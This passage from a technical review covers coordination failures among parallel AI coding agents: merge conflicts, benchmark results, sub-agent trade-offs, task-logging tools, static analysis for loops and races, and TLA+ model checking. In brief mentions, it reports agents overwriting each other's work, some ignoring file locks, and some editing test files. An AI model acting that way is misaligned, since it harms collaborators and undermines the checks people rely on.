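Git compares text, so it misses changes that are incompatible only in meaning. Suppose agent A renames a function from `get_price` to `fetch_price` and updates every call to it. Meanwhile, agent B adds an invoice page in a new file that calls `get_price`. Each branch passes its tests, and Git merges the two without a conflict, but the invoice page now calls a function that does not exist.

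A compiler or a test can catch a semantic conflict such as a missing function, but some semantic conflicts raise no error. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes one in which agent A adds a cache of recently used prices and clears a price from it whenever the existing update function changes that price. Agent B adds a bulk update that writes directly to the database. After the merge, a bulk update that lowers a cached price from 100 to 80 leaves the old price in the cache, so it still shows as 100.

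### How often pull requests collide

Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, studied 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents opened in 2,807 open-source repositories, using data from December 2024 to July 2025. Of these, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent-written request in the same repository. Overlapping requests have the opportunity to collide, but the figure does not show how many did. Busy projects also dominate it. Only 40.2% of the repositories had any overlap, and ten repositories accounted for 91.4% of the overlapping pairs.

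To measure conflicts, the researchers sampled 747 overlapping pairs and used Git to replay the merge of the two branches in each, which they could do for 716 pairs. Textual conflicts occurred in 19.8% of pairs when the same product, such as OpenAI's Codex, had written both requests, and in 41.7% when different vendors' products had written them. About 42% of the conflicts that Git reported arose because one agent had deleted a file that the other had edited, or because both had created the same file with different contents, rather than from overlapping edits.

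The gap between 41.7% and 19.8% could mean that agents from different vendors work badly together, or that repositories using several vendors are more prone to conflicts in general. Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, compared mixed-vendor pairs with same-product pairs within the 60 repositories that had both. In those repositories, 43.3% of the mixed-vendor pairs conflicted, compared with 28.3% of the same-product pairs. If mixing vendors made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

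Some products also conflict with themselves more often than others do. Based on those rates, the researchers expected 37.4% of the mixed pairs to conflict, close to the 41.7% they saw. They therefore do not claim that mixing vendors causes conflicts, though 60 repositories are too few to rule it out.

Two agents' branches can conflict even when their pull requests have no edited file in common, as happened in 79 of the 167 conflicts (47.3%). Suppose agent A starts a branch on Monday and edits the payment file, and on Tuesday the maintainers merge someone else's change to that file. On Wednesday, agent B starts a branch from the updated main version and edits only the search page. B's branch conflicts with A's because it includes Tuesday's change to the payment file.

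Subramanian and colleagues were able to rebuild 48 of the 79 pairs from a common starting version, and all 48 merged cleanly. At least some of the conflicts in the sample therefore came from out-of-date branches. A tool that only compares lists of edited files would miss these conflicts. A trial merge takes a median of 0.02 seconds, so a team can test every pair.

*AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) tested agents' pull requests for conflicts with the main branch, not with each other, and found conflicts in 27.67% of 107,026 pull requests. This rate is probably too high for agents' pull requests in general, because the study excluded those already merged, and conflicts make a pull request harder to merge. Of the 932,791 pull requests in the original collection, at least 3.2% (29,609) had conflicts. The share could be higher because some merged pull requests may have had conflicts that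 someone fixed.

Human programmers' changes also conflict. *Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks* (Brun, Holmes and colleagues, 2013) found textual conflicts in 16% of merges across nine open-source projects. In the three projects whose tests could be run, another 1% of merges had no textual conflict but failed to build, and 6% built but failed their tests. The studies of agents' pull requests did not build or test the merged code, so their rates leave out semantic conflicts like these.

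### Patches that pass alone and fail together

Xia and colleagues created the STALE benchmark to measure semantic conflicts between two patches, or sets of code changes, that start from the same version of a project. They run one combined set of tests on each patch alone and then on both together. They count interference only when a test passes with each patch alone but fails with the pair.

They adopted this method after their first one overstated interference. At first, they ran only a patch's own tests on that patch, but ran both patches' tests on the merged code. If patch B alone broke one of patch A's tests, the failure appeared only after the merge and looked like interference. Some agents had also edited the test files. Correcting both problems removed nearly all the apparent interference in tasks from real project history.

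The tasks came from 417 pairs of merged Django pull requests that had edited at least one file in common. Agents solved the two tasks in each pair without seeing each other's work. Only one of 834 runs showed interference, and it involved a single test.

The researchers also built tasks around 12 real Django functions. A script renamed a function, added a required argument or changed the type of value it returned, while GPT-5.5 wrote code that had to use the function. The patches interfered in 105 of 108 runs (97%). When GPT-5.5 received a short description of the finished change, 89 of the 108 runs succeeded. The 97% rate is largely a result of the design, since code that calls a function by its old name fails once that name is gone. The effect of the description is more informative, though agents working in parallel would rarely have a complete description of a finished change.

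Semantic conflicts almost never appeared in the historical tasks but occurred nearly every time in the constructed ones. Xia and colleagues attribute the difference to development and review, which remove conflicts before they reach the repository's history. For example, if the maintainers merge agent A's rename first, agent B's invoice page fails its tests, and B changes the call to `fetch_price` before the maintainers accept the page. The history then contains two compatible requests and no sign of the conflict.

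The benchmark's filters remove more of these cases because B's final patch would not work on the version from before the rename, which leaves the pair without a suitable starting version. In one batch, about a third of the candidate pairs failed this kind of check, and another 36% had textual conflicts. The explanation is plausible, but Xia and colleagues did not observe the repairs. Neither result is an estimate of how often agents' unreviewed patches break each other.

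Brun and colleagues replayed merges and tested each one before later repairs, which may be why they found test failures in 6% of merges. However, they counted every merge that built but failed its tests, which could include merges where one branch had already broken the tests.

*BulkPR-Bench* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also uses constructed tasks, because a project's history shows only the combinations of changes that its maintainers tried. It contains 581 new pull requests for 18 real repositories, with conflicts and dependencies that the public tests did not always reveal. Six models had to choose which requests to merge and in what order. Only 8 of 324 runs handled a whole queue correctly. On groups of related requests, the best model scored 66.6%, against 53.1% for the best simple policy that took requests one at a time.

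### Working in parallel or taking turns

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, studied pairs of agents with separate requests from different users. Their benchmark, ParallACT, has 155 pairs of tasks of two kinds:

- **Complementary tasks** need a shared interface. For example, one agent writes a lookup function and the other writes code that uses it, so they have to agree on whether it returns a list or a dictionary.
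- **Contradictory tasks** need different changes to the same code. For example, one user wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, another wants it in descending order, and both agents rewrite the same sorting call. A joint solution exists, but merging two separate solutions does not produce it.

The researchers combined parallel work in three ways: by applying both sets of edits, by running an ordinary Git merge, and by having a model resolve conflicts. A run passed if any of these produced code that satisfied both users. The table gives results for Claude Opus 4.8, with token use relative to one agent doing both tasks.

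| Arrangement | Contradictory: passed | Contradictory: tokens | Complementary: passed | Complementary: tokens |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| One agent with both tasks | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| Parallel, with messages | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Parallel, with messages and the other's task | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |
| One agent after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
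| Two alternating turns each | 50% | 1.88 | 80% | 1.49 |

Better merging helped only a little. When Opus agents worked on contradictory tasks without knowing about each other, 10% of runs passed when both sets of edits were applied, 14% when Git merged them, and 16% when a model resolved the conflicts. With open-weight models, using a model to resolve conflicts raised the average pass rate from 9% with Git to 19%, still far below the 60% with a single handoff.

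In 58% of the failures on contradictory tasks, each agent's code passed its own tests but no combination worked. Git reported a conflict in nearly all of these cases, which made them easy to detect. Complementary tasks more often failed silently. In 53% of their failures, the code merged cleanly but the two halves used mismatched names, function arguments or data formats.

Agents usually sent messages before editing, but the recipients read only 21–23% of them before making their first edit and never read about a third. Telling each agent the other's task worked much better, partly because most pairs then agreed on who would change the contested code.

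In the single handoff, the second agent starts from the first agent's finished code. This more than tripled Opus's success on contradictory tasks with almost no change in token use, but the second agent has to wait. The second agent can also erase the first agent's work, which happened in 23% of handoffs on contradictory tasks. The first user's requirement was met in 37% of those runs, compared with 73% of the others. Working one after the other made the runs serializable, but it did not guarantee that both users got what they wanted.

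Showing agents the history of earlier edits raised the rate of overwriting from 15% to 30% of handoffs. They often treated the other agent's edits as failed attempts at their own task and replaced them. Without the history, they sometimes accepted the same code as existing behavior and built on it.

Mediratta and colleagues chose tasks that require coordination, so their results do not show how often ordinary tasks conflict. They also argue that taking turns is impractical for hundreds of agents. Subramanian and colleagues estimated the delay from taking turns by replaying the pull-request histories of 97 repositories in a simulation. Handling requests one at a time prevented all overlaps between edited files but made the work take 167% longer in the median repository. Delaying only the requests that seemed likely to overlap prevented about 92% of overlaps and made the work take 65% longer.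 Subramanian and colleagues assumed that agents would make the same edits however long they waited.

### When parallel sub-agents help

Agents that share a goal can divide the work more deliberately, but this does not always help. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared a single agent with a main agent that could run up to 20 sub-agents at once. The task was to build a complete program or library, scored with hidden tests.

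On randomly chosen tasks, sub-agents raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, the single agent did at least as well. In one set of tasks, two runs of the same setup differed by about 7 points on average, so a single comparison is weak evidence of whether sub-agents helped.

The gain was larger on hard tasks in which agents could run the original program and compare its output with their own. Sub-agents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 8.8 points on average and increased the cost by 275%. Telling a single agent to explore the original program first raised the score by 6.7 points and increased the cost by 50%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from extra checking rather than parallel work. The median gains support this less clearly, at 4.9 points for sub-agents and 1.3 for the instruction. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol,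 the average gain from sub-agents fell to 2.8 points.

Dividing the work also left gaps between the parts. In one run, a main agent wrote the core of an interpreter for the Lua programming language and assigned its nine standard libraries to sub-agents. Some libraries needed access to the interpreter's call stack (its record of which functions are running), but no agent provided it. The multi-agent version failed 76 tests that the single agent's version passed, 69 of them because of this missing access.

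In longer runs, agents sometimes changed code that every input passes through, and the new code then rejected valid inputs for other features. Single agents made this mistake too, but runs with sub-agents recovered less reliably. Two of 30 extended multi-agent runs ended with a program that did not build, compared with none of 38 single-agent runs. Lyu, Yin and Zhang found that in the multi-agent runs, the agents' own checks missed nearly all cases where valid inputs were rejected, because the checks did not include those inputs.

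In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three coding products on 354 tasks, with and without sub-agents. When the task was to fix a single issue in an existing repository, enabling sub-agents lowered Claude Code's success rate from 83% to 59% and Kimi Code's from 77% to 59%, while Codex stayed at 71%. Results on larger tasks were mixed.

A main agent that waits for a whole batch of sub-agents can run out of time before it uses the work they have finished. In one failed run, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing biological sequences. Its main agent started 20 sub-agents and waited for all of them, assuming that each could take up to two hours. When time ran out, only two had reported back. Five others had saved code that the main agent never checked, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests. Cursor's lead agent had the same weakness when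 it waited for its slowest worker.

### Recording work before the pull request

Pull requests leave out much of what agents do before review, including duplicate work they abandon. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) introduces grite, an open-source tool that records this activity. It stores a task list inside the Git repository, so agents can share it along with the code, without a central server.

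Whenever an agent claims, changes or closes a task, grite logs the agent, the time, the result of any claim, and whether the change conflicted with another agent's. Agents claim tasks with leases, which are locks that expire, so a crashed agent cannot hold a task forever. When copies of the log differ, grite combines their entries and applies them in a fixed order, so every copy reaches the same state. If two agents add different labels to a task, both survive, but if they give it different titles, only one remains current and the log keeps a record of the other.

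Sarkar compared three arrangements in which up to 32 agents chose tasks from a common pool. The baseline had no coordination. The agents were simple scripts, not LLMs, and the tasks did not involve real code. The table gives the results for 32 agents.

| Arrangement | Completions that repeated a finished task | Conflicting edits | Distinct tasks finished per round |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
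| Leases only | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Leases and a shared record of finished tasks | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

Leases alone left most of the duplication because they prevent two agents from doing a task at the same time, but not from repeating it later. The drop to zero duplication follows almost directly from the scripts' rules, which made agents check the shared record and skip finished tasks. LLM agents might follow such rules less reliably. Cursor's agents sometimes changed a shared file without taking its lock, and grite cannot force agents to respect a lease.

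In a separate run with heavier competition, Sarkar searched the log automatically for three kinds of failure:

| Failure found in the log | No coordination | Leases only | Leases and shared record |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Conflicting edits | 104 | 192 | 12 |
| Repeating a finished task | 36 | 180 | 0 |
| Lock starvation (repeated failed claims) | 0 | 128 | 12 |

Here, leases alone produced more conflicting edits than no coordination, whereas in the main comparison they produced fewer, so their effect depends heavily on the setup. Pull-request history would show little of this, because a failed claim never becomes a commit. The toolkit can also search for abandoned claims and attempted deadlocks, but Sarkar gives no counts for either.

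The same searches can run on logs from real LLM agents, though Sarkar has not yet collected any. Grite's log would still not show how often semantic conflicts occur, because it records what happens to tasks, not whether two pieces of code work together. To measure that, researchers would also need each agent's patch from before review and the version of the code the agent started from, so they could test the patches alone and together.

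## Static analysis of agent programs

Static analysis looks for faults in a program without running it, whereas logs and experiments reveal failures only after agents have run. This is useful for agents because their runs cost money and vary. It is often feasible because many developers specify in code which agent can pass work to which. A tool can turn that code into a delegation graph, then search the graph for loops that never end and for steps that overwrite each other's data.

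### From code to a graph

LangChain's *Graph API overview* describes a LangGraph workflow as nodes, edges and shared state. A node is a function that does one step of the work, such as running an agent. A normal edge always leads to the same next node, while a conditional edge calls a function that picks the next node during the run. When a node has several outgoing normal edges, their target nodes run in parallel. Any node can update the named fields that make up the shared state.

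General-purpose code checkers miss most faults in agent workflows that are built as graphs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* that these checkers detect the function calls that add nodes and edges, but not the graph that the calls build. Their tool, APSIS, reads the workflow object after the framework has built it. IAL-Scan, by Hou and colleagues, analyzes the source text instead.

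Other frameworks define the graph less directly. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) recovers it from the order of tasks in CrewAI, the order of speakers in AutoGen and the nesting of agents in Google's Agent Development Kit. Each of these analysis tools translates what it finds into a common format, so the same checks work for every framework it supports.

Whether a program will stop is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every program. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) explains that verification tools therefore approximate the answer. Finding exactly which operations can race is also undecidable, according to *Instrumentation Optimization for Practical Dynamic Race Detection* (2025). A tool can find every loop in a finite graph quickly and exactly, but the graph may include paths that the program never takes or omit paths that it does take.

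### A loop with no exit

Chen and colleagues illustrate the loop in the $47,000 story with a workflow of three steps: research, analyze and verify. Research leads to analyze, analyze leads to verify, and verify always leads back to analyze. A tool can find the fault as follows:

1. It lists the three arrows, the starting point (research) and the END marker, which no arrow reaches.
2. It finds the strongly connected components, the largest groups of nodes in which every node has a path to every other. Analyze and verify lead to each other, so they form one component. Research leads to both, but neither leads back, so it is a component by itself.
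3. It discards research, because a single node forms a loop only if it has an arrow to itself.
4. It looks for an arrow out of the remaining component. The arrows from analyze and verify lead only to each other, so the tool reports a loop with no exit.

Agentproof instead searches backward from END, marking every node that has a path to it, and reports any unmarked node that a run can reach. Here it would report research as well as the other two nodes. The backward search detects that a run will get trapped, and the strongly connected component identifies the nodes where that happens.

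LangGraph compiles this workflow without an error and stops it only during a run, at the step limit.

### Two steps that write one field

Suppose two agents review a contract in parallel. One checks the legal terms, the other checks the prices, and both write to a field called "summary". APSIS has a rule for such cases, which amounts to three questions:

1. Can the two steps run at the same time? Neither has a path to the other, so the tool assumes that they can.
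2. Do they write to the same field? Both write to "summary".
3. Does the field have a merge rule? LangGraph calls such a rule a reducer. "Summary" has none, so a new value replaces the old one, and the tool reports a race.

The developer can fix this by making the field a list and adding a reducer that appends each new entry. The list then keeps both reviews, though they may still contradict each other.

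In LangGraph, this race may cause a crash instead of a lost update. LangChain's *INVALID CONCURRENT GRAPH UPDATE* explains that the framework raises an error if two nodes write to such a field in the same step. But if the legal branch has one more node than the price branch, the writes fall in different steps, and the legal review replaces the price review without an error. The static rule detects the race whether or not the writes fall in the same step.

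The published rule for the first question can be wrong in both directions. If a router picks only one of two branches, neither branch has a path to the other, so the rule treats them as parallel, although they never run together. If a planner starts two workers and both report back to it for another round, each worker has a path to the other through the planner, so the rule treats them as sequential and misses the race.

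### Whether a limit covers the loop

Suppose the developer repairs the three-step workflow by letting verify go to END when it approves the analysis. The loop now has an exit, so the structural check passes. But a model decides whether to take the exit, and it may never approve. IAL-Scan checks whether anything else limits the number of passes:

1. It parses the Python code and records every loop, retry, model call, tool call, update to stored state, exit and limit.
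2. It adds connections that exist only through a framework, such as a handoff between agents or a tool that the developer registers in one file and a dispatcher calls from another.
3. It builds a graph from these records and finds the strongly connected components. It leaves out exits and limits at this stage, because they describe how a loop might stop, not how it repeats.
4. It keeps loops that a run can reach and that call models or tools or make the stored state grow.
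5. It works out what decides whether the loop repeats, and whether a limit covers that decision or the whole loop.
6. For unclear cases, an LLM reads the relevant code and can dismiss the report.

The fifth step tests bound coverage. Suppose a program runs a writer agent with a limit of ten turns, sends the draft to an evaluator and repeats until the evaluator approves. If the writer finishes each draft in three turns, it never reaches its limit, and a hundred rejected drafts use 300 turns. IAL-Scan would class the outer loop as uncovered because the limit applies to each run of the writer separately and the loop keeps starting new runs. A cap of five drafts would cover the loop and limit the writer to 50 turns in total.

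A loop's exit can also be in the wrong place. In the open-source project Bisheng, Hou and colleagues found a loop that keeps calling a model as long as its replies contain tool requests. The code has a break command, but it ends only an inner loop over the tools requested in one reply, so the outer loop continues. Each web search adds to the message history, making every call longer than the last.

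Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python repositories that used any of eight agent frameworks. The tool made 74 reports, and manual review confirmed 68 of them (91.9%) in 47 projects.

| Failure pattern | Confirmed | Projects |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Retrying after an error, with no cap | 17 | 10 |
| Calling tools repeatedly, with no cap | 16 | 11 |
| Multi-agent chat with no limit on turns | 14 | 13 |
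| Workflow loop with no effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that restart the agent, with no cap | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition through a runner, delegation or an evaluator | 5 | 4 |

Many of these are not coordination failures, since a single agent can produce either of the first two patterns, which make up almost half of the total. For instance, when the model returns an empty reply in an NVIDIA example assistant, the program adds "Respond with a real output." to the history and tries again, with no limit on attempts. The 14 multi-agent chats are the clearest cases involving several agents.

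The reviewers confirmed that the code had no strong limit on the loop, but not that a loop had ever run away. Because a model may nearly always stop in time, the 68 cases are only places where a runaway loop is possible. Their count cannot be compared with the number of incidents in working systems.

### How much the LLM filter contributes

Hou and colleagues also switched off parts of IAL-Scan one at a time on the 264 projects in which the full tool had found at least one candidate before the LLM filter.

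| Version | Candidates before the filter | Reports | Confirmed failures | False alarms |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Full tool | 340 | 74 | 68 | 6 |
| No knowledge of frameworks | 910 | 276 | 61 | 215 |
| No check that a loop involves agents | 1,453 | 87 | 62 | 25 |
| No test of bound coverage | 365 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| No removal of harmless loops | 696 | 103 | 62 | 41 |
| No LLM filter | 340 | 340 | 68 | 272 |

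Without the LLM filter, only one candidate in five was a confirmed failure, so the tool's high precision depends on combining graph search with model judgment. Knowledge of the frameworks was also important for avoiding false alarms. The bound-coverage test removed only 25 candidates, perhaps because an earlier stage had already discarded many ordinary loops with limits.

The smaller differences in confirmed failures may be due to chance. Three identical runs of the full tool found 68, 64 and 60 of the known failures, because the filter's judgments varied. The list of 68 known failures came from the first run, so later runs could match its score but not beat it. The versions that found 60 to 62 did no worse than the full tool's lowest-scoring run. The choice of model made a larger difference. With GPT-5.4-mini as the filter, the tool made 136 reports but found only 41 of the failures.

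IAL-Scan's recall, the share of all such failures that it finds, is unknown. To look for misses, Hou and colleagues used OpenAI's Codex and a direct model prompt to search the same 264 projects, then reviewed 239 places that only these methods had flagged. They found seven more failures. If those were the only misses, recall would be 68 out of 75, or 91%. But Codex timed out or failed in 75 of the projects, and the direct prompt covered only about a third of the Python files. Neither method was used on the other 6,285 repositories, where IAL-Scan had found no candidates.

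All six false alarms came from real loops whose limits the tool did not recognize. One relied on a framework's default limit, and others had counters or time limits elsewhere in the code. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) reports the same difficulty in a study of 835 agent configuration files. An early version of Liu's checker flagged 483 files for having no way to stop. The framework handled stopping for 300 of them, and another 95 set a cap on steps. The checker found no stopping mechanism for the remaining 88.

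Liu then checked 50 of the tool's error reports, of all kinds, against the rest of each repository. Only 27 (54%) were correct. In the other 23, Python code or an environment variable supplied the setting reported missing. When the tool also read the Python code, its precision rose to 96% on the same sample and 100% on a larger one. A checker that reads only the configuration file can easily report a limit as missing when it is set in another file.

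### Faults that the arrows do not show

IAL-Scan checks only for endless loops. Chen and colleagues designed APSIS for a wider range of faults, based on 861 issue reports from 13 frameworks. They classified 783 of the reports as workflow bugs, and estimate that about three quarters of those bugs cannot be detected from the topology alone.

Agents with the same dependency graph can loop forever or deadlock, depending on whether an agent waits for all its inputs. Suppose agent A receives the user's request and a result from C, B receives a result from A, and C receives a result from B, forming the cycle A → B → C → A. If A starts as soon as either input arrives, the three agents can keep triggering one another forever. If A waits for both, none of them ever runs, because C's result depends on A.

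APSIS therefore labels each part of the graph with its behavior, such as which inputs a step requires, how a field merges writes and what role an agent plays. Chen and colleagues wrote twelve rules, in six categories, that use these labels and the graph's arrows. They tested the rules on 135 bugs from their collection, with and without the rules that depend on behavior.

| Kind of bug | Example | Found by structure alone | Found by all rules |
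| :- | :- | -: | -: |
| Stalled or runaway workflow | A step waits for an input that nothing supplies. | 24% | 81% |
| Broken data handoff | A step sends a type of message that no later step accepts. | 79% | 84% |
| Misrouted work | A router sends work to a misspelled step name. | 64% | 88% |
| Corrupted shared state | Parallel steps write one field that has no merge rule. | 31% | 81% |
| Unconnected sub-workflow | A nested workflow never receives an input it requires. | 77% | 85% |
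| Role or approval error | An agent meant only to choose the next speaker also has tools. | 78% | 89% |

Overall, analyzing structure alone found 50% of the bugs, and using the full set of rules found 84%. The gain was largest for stalled workflows and corrupted state, the two categories closest to deadlocks, endless loops and races.

The test paired each bug with a corrected version of the same workflow, so Chen and colleagues could also count false alarms. They compared APSIS with CodeQL, a general code checker, and with three LLMs that read each workflow looking for bugs.

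| Method | Bugs found | False alarms on corrected versions |
| :- | -: | -: |
| APSIS | 84% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 88% | 67% |
| CodeQL | 7% | 3% |
| CodeQL with added workflow checks | 17% | 6% |
| The frameworks' own checks | 0% | 0% |

The LLMs found about as many bugs as APSIS but also reported bugs in half or more of the corrected workflows. They named the right category of bug in only 39% to 44% of the faulty workflows. The prompt may have contributed to the false alarms, because it asked six questions about each workflow, one per category. If the answers were independent, a false-alarm rate of 12% per question would produce a rate of 54% per workflow. Newer models might do better.

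APSIS's precision was 91% in a test where half of the workflows had a bug. If only 50 of 1,000 workflows had one, then at the same detection and false-alarm rates APSIS would find 42 of them and raise 76 false alarms, so only about 36% of its reports would be correct. For GPT-5.5, the figure would be about 7%.

The 84% recall applies only to bugs that met the benchmark's criteria. Each bug had to leave a visible difference between the graphs of the faulty and corrected workflows, be reproducible from a small example, and have a fix that the maintainers had accepted. A race that depends on what two agents write to a database through free-form commands might not meet the first criterion. The rules were also developed from 31 reports in the same collection, so unfamiliar projects are a harder test.

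Chen and colleagues ran that test on more than 40 active projects and found 36 new bugs in 21 repositories. Maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. At least 16 of the 36 involved corrupted shared state. In one, an approval could resume the wrong run because concurrent runs shared a single slot for their identifier. Two others were limits that could never take effect, one because its counter of sub-agent failures kept resetting and the other because the step limit was in code that the loop never reached.

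Another of the new bugs matches the contract example. In a sample workflow from NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit, parallel steps summarized batches of text and wrote to one list that had no reducer. Larger jobs could lose a summary or crash, but small jobs produced only one batch and worked, so a developer who tested with a short text would have seen no problem. NVIDIA later added the reducer.

This is good evidence that static analysis finds real coordination bugs before they cause trouble. It does not establish APSIS's precision on ordinary projects, because Chen and colleagues don't say how many false reports they discarded.

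### Rules about the order of steps

Some faults depend on the order in which steps happen, even if every step can run and every loop has an exit. Agentproof combines six structural checks with rules about order. The structural checks look for:

- exits that no run can reach
- steps from which no run can reach an exit
- dead ends
- routers with unconditional arrows
- tool steps that do not list their tools
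- missing human approval, where the developer requires it

In one test case, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails but does not connect it to the step that sends them. Replies to urgent emails still go out, but replies to ordinary ones silently stop at the draft. Agentproof reports the path to the dead end.

A rule about order might require an agent to release a lock before taking it again. Agentproof turns such a rule into a state machine with three states, which here would be free, held and violated. It searches every reachable combination of a workflow step and a machine state. Suppose the workflow goes from "lock" to "edit", then to "release" if the edit works or back to "lock" if it fails. On the failing path, the first "lock" moves the machine from free to held, "edit" leaves it there, and the second "lock" moves it to violated. The tool reports this path without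 running the agent. A workflow with 12 steps and a three-state rule has at most 36 combinations, so the search ends even if the workflow could loop forever.

The published version of this kind of rule detects a violation only when the first action happens again, so an agent that takes the lock once and never releases it would pass. One of the sample rules from Xavier and colleagues has the same weakness. It is meant to ensure that deployments have approval, but it requires the approval to come after one deployment and before the next. A workflow could therefore pass even if it deployed before asking for approval, or deployed once and never asked.

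An optional structural check handles approval better. It deletes every human-approval step from the graph and tests whether a run can still reach the deployment. If it can, some path bypasses approval.

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows they had written themselves, some with deliberate faults. It found structural defects in five, including all the planted ones, and a lack of human approval in ten. Because it searches every path, it also found a missing review that ten random simulated runs of the same workflow had not revealed. Structural checks on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes took about a tenth of a second.

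These results show that the checks work on clean examples, but they don't measure how common the defects are. Translation from real code may be less reliable. For instance, Agentproof identifies a human-approval step in LangGraph by looking for "human" in its name, so it would misclassify a step called "manager sign-off" as an ordinary model call.

### What the code leaves open

Static tools work best when developers fix the graph in advance, but many systems let the model decide part of it. LangGraph's Send feature starts one copy of a step for each item in a list, and LangChain recommends it when the number of items is not known until the program runs. Its Command feature lets a step choose the next step while it runs.

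APSIS considers every destination it can identify before the run and treats any arrow with an unidentified destination as unsafe, which can cause false alarms. IAL-Scan records an unknown destination but draws no arrow to it, so it can miss loops. Neither approach helps much if every agent can hand work to every other. Ten such agents have 90 possible handoffs and form a single strongly connected component. The graph then contains every possible loop but does not show which ones will occur, so the only useful check is whether a limit covers them all.

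Coding agents often decide during a run how many sub-agents to start and which files each will change. Li and colleagues found cases in which such agents wrote to the same or related files at once, or changed a shared environment while others were using it. Static analysis would miss these conflicts because the source code doesn't list in advance the agents that will make the changes. It would also miss the race between the two Kubernetes agents, because each agent chose during the run what to read and change in the cluster.

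A tool also needs access to the code. Suppose one company's purchasing agent sends questions to a supplier's sales agent, which may send questions back. The purchasing company's graph ends at the sales agent, and the supplier's graph ends at the purchasing agent. Neither graph contains a loop, but the combined system does. To find it, someone would have to join the two graphs or search a formal model of the whole exchange.

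Static analysis cannot establish whether a loop is making progress, even with access to all the code. Hou and colleagues exclude loops whose only fault is a lack of progress. If a worker and a reviewer keep undoing each other's changes under a limit of 1,000 rounds, IAL-Scan will correctly find that the limit covers the loop, but the agents may still use all 1,000 rounds and end with the file unchanged.

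## Model checking and protocols that cannot deadlock

Many deadlocks depend on the order in which agents take locks and wait for messages, which a graph of which agents can pass work to which doesn't show. A model checker searches every possible order before the agents run. It needs a formal model that defines the system's possible starting states and the steps it can take from each state. The checker follows those steps until it has visited every reachable state.

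### Two agents and two locks

Suppose a developer agent merges code and a test agent tests it. Each needs sole use of both the repository and the test server, and releases both when it finishes. The developer locks the repository first and then the server, while the test agent locks the server first and then the repository. At any moment, each agent holds no locks, its first lock or both locks, or has finished, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. Three are impossible because both agents would hold the same lock. The checker reaches the other 13:

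| State | Developer | Test agent | Possible next states |
| -: | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | holds nothing | holds nothing | 2 or 3 |
| 2 | holds repository | holds nothing | 4 or 5 |
| 3 | holds nothing | holds server | 4 or 6 |
| 4 | holds repository | holds server | none |
| 5 | holds both | holds nothing | 7 |
| 6 | holds nothing | holds both | 8 |
| 7 | finished | holds nothing | 9 |
| 8 | holds nothing | finished | 10 |
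| 9 | finished | holds server | 11 |
| 10 | holds repository | finished | 12 |
| 11 | finished | holds both | 13 |
| 12 | holds both | finished | 13 |
| 13 | finished | finished | normal end |

State 4 is a deadlock because each agent needs the lock that the other holds. The checker reports a path to it in which the developer locks the repository (state 2) and then the test agent locks the server (state 4). Ordinary tests can miss this deadlock. If each agent usually takes its second lock a few milliseconds after its first, thousands of runs may succeed before one in which the other agent acts in that gap.

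A fixed locking order removes the deadlock. If both agents lock the repository first, a second search reaches only 12 states, all of which lead to the normal end. The order adds some waiting, because the test agent can no longer lock the server while the developer has the repository.

TLA+ is a language for writing such models, and TLC is a model checker for it. Lamport, Matthews and colleagues explain in *Specifying and Verifying Systems With TLA+* that TLC reports a deadlock when it reaches a state with no possible next state, and gives the shortest path to that state. TLC can check safety properties, which rule out bad states such as two agents holding the same lock, and liveness properties, which require progress, for example that every agent waiting for a lock eventually gets it.

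TLC searches a finite version of a system, with a set number of agents and limits on things like message queues, so it misses faults that appear only in larger versions. In one multiprocessor protocol, the simplest run that exposed a bug involved four processors, two memory locations and more than 15 messages. Lamport and colleagues found the bug by writing a proof, and judged that a model large enough to contain it would have had too many states to search.

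### Drafting, checking and repairing a protocol

Someone still has to write the formal specification to be checked, and LLMs have been poor at doing this unaided. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested six LLMs on descriptions of 100 systems, with one attempt at each. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote 16 correct specifications, or 26 when the prompt included the names that the checker expected. A specification could also pass the checker without verifying much about the system. Of the 30 passing specifications from the three strongest LLMs, nine never left their starting state, and another nine checked only that values had the right type.

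Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, made the job easier by giving the LLM a more familiar language, a skeleton to fill in and feedback from TLC. Their system works as follows:

1. An LLM reads a plain-language description of a task and writes a topology. As well as the agents and the channels between them, this lists the locks, any counters for pooled resources, and the messages that each channel may carry.
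2. Ordinary software checks the topology for mistakes, such as a channel to an agent that does not exist, and generates the skeleton of a program.
3. The LLM fills in each agent's steps in PlusCal, a language that resembles ordinary code and translates into TLA+. Where an agent will have to make a choice, such as approving a draft or asking for changes, the LLM writes both branches.
4. TLC searches for deadlocks, for two agents holding the same lock, and for locks still held or messages still unread when the agents finish.
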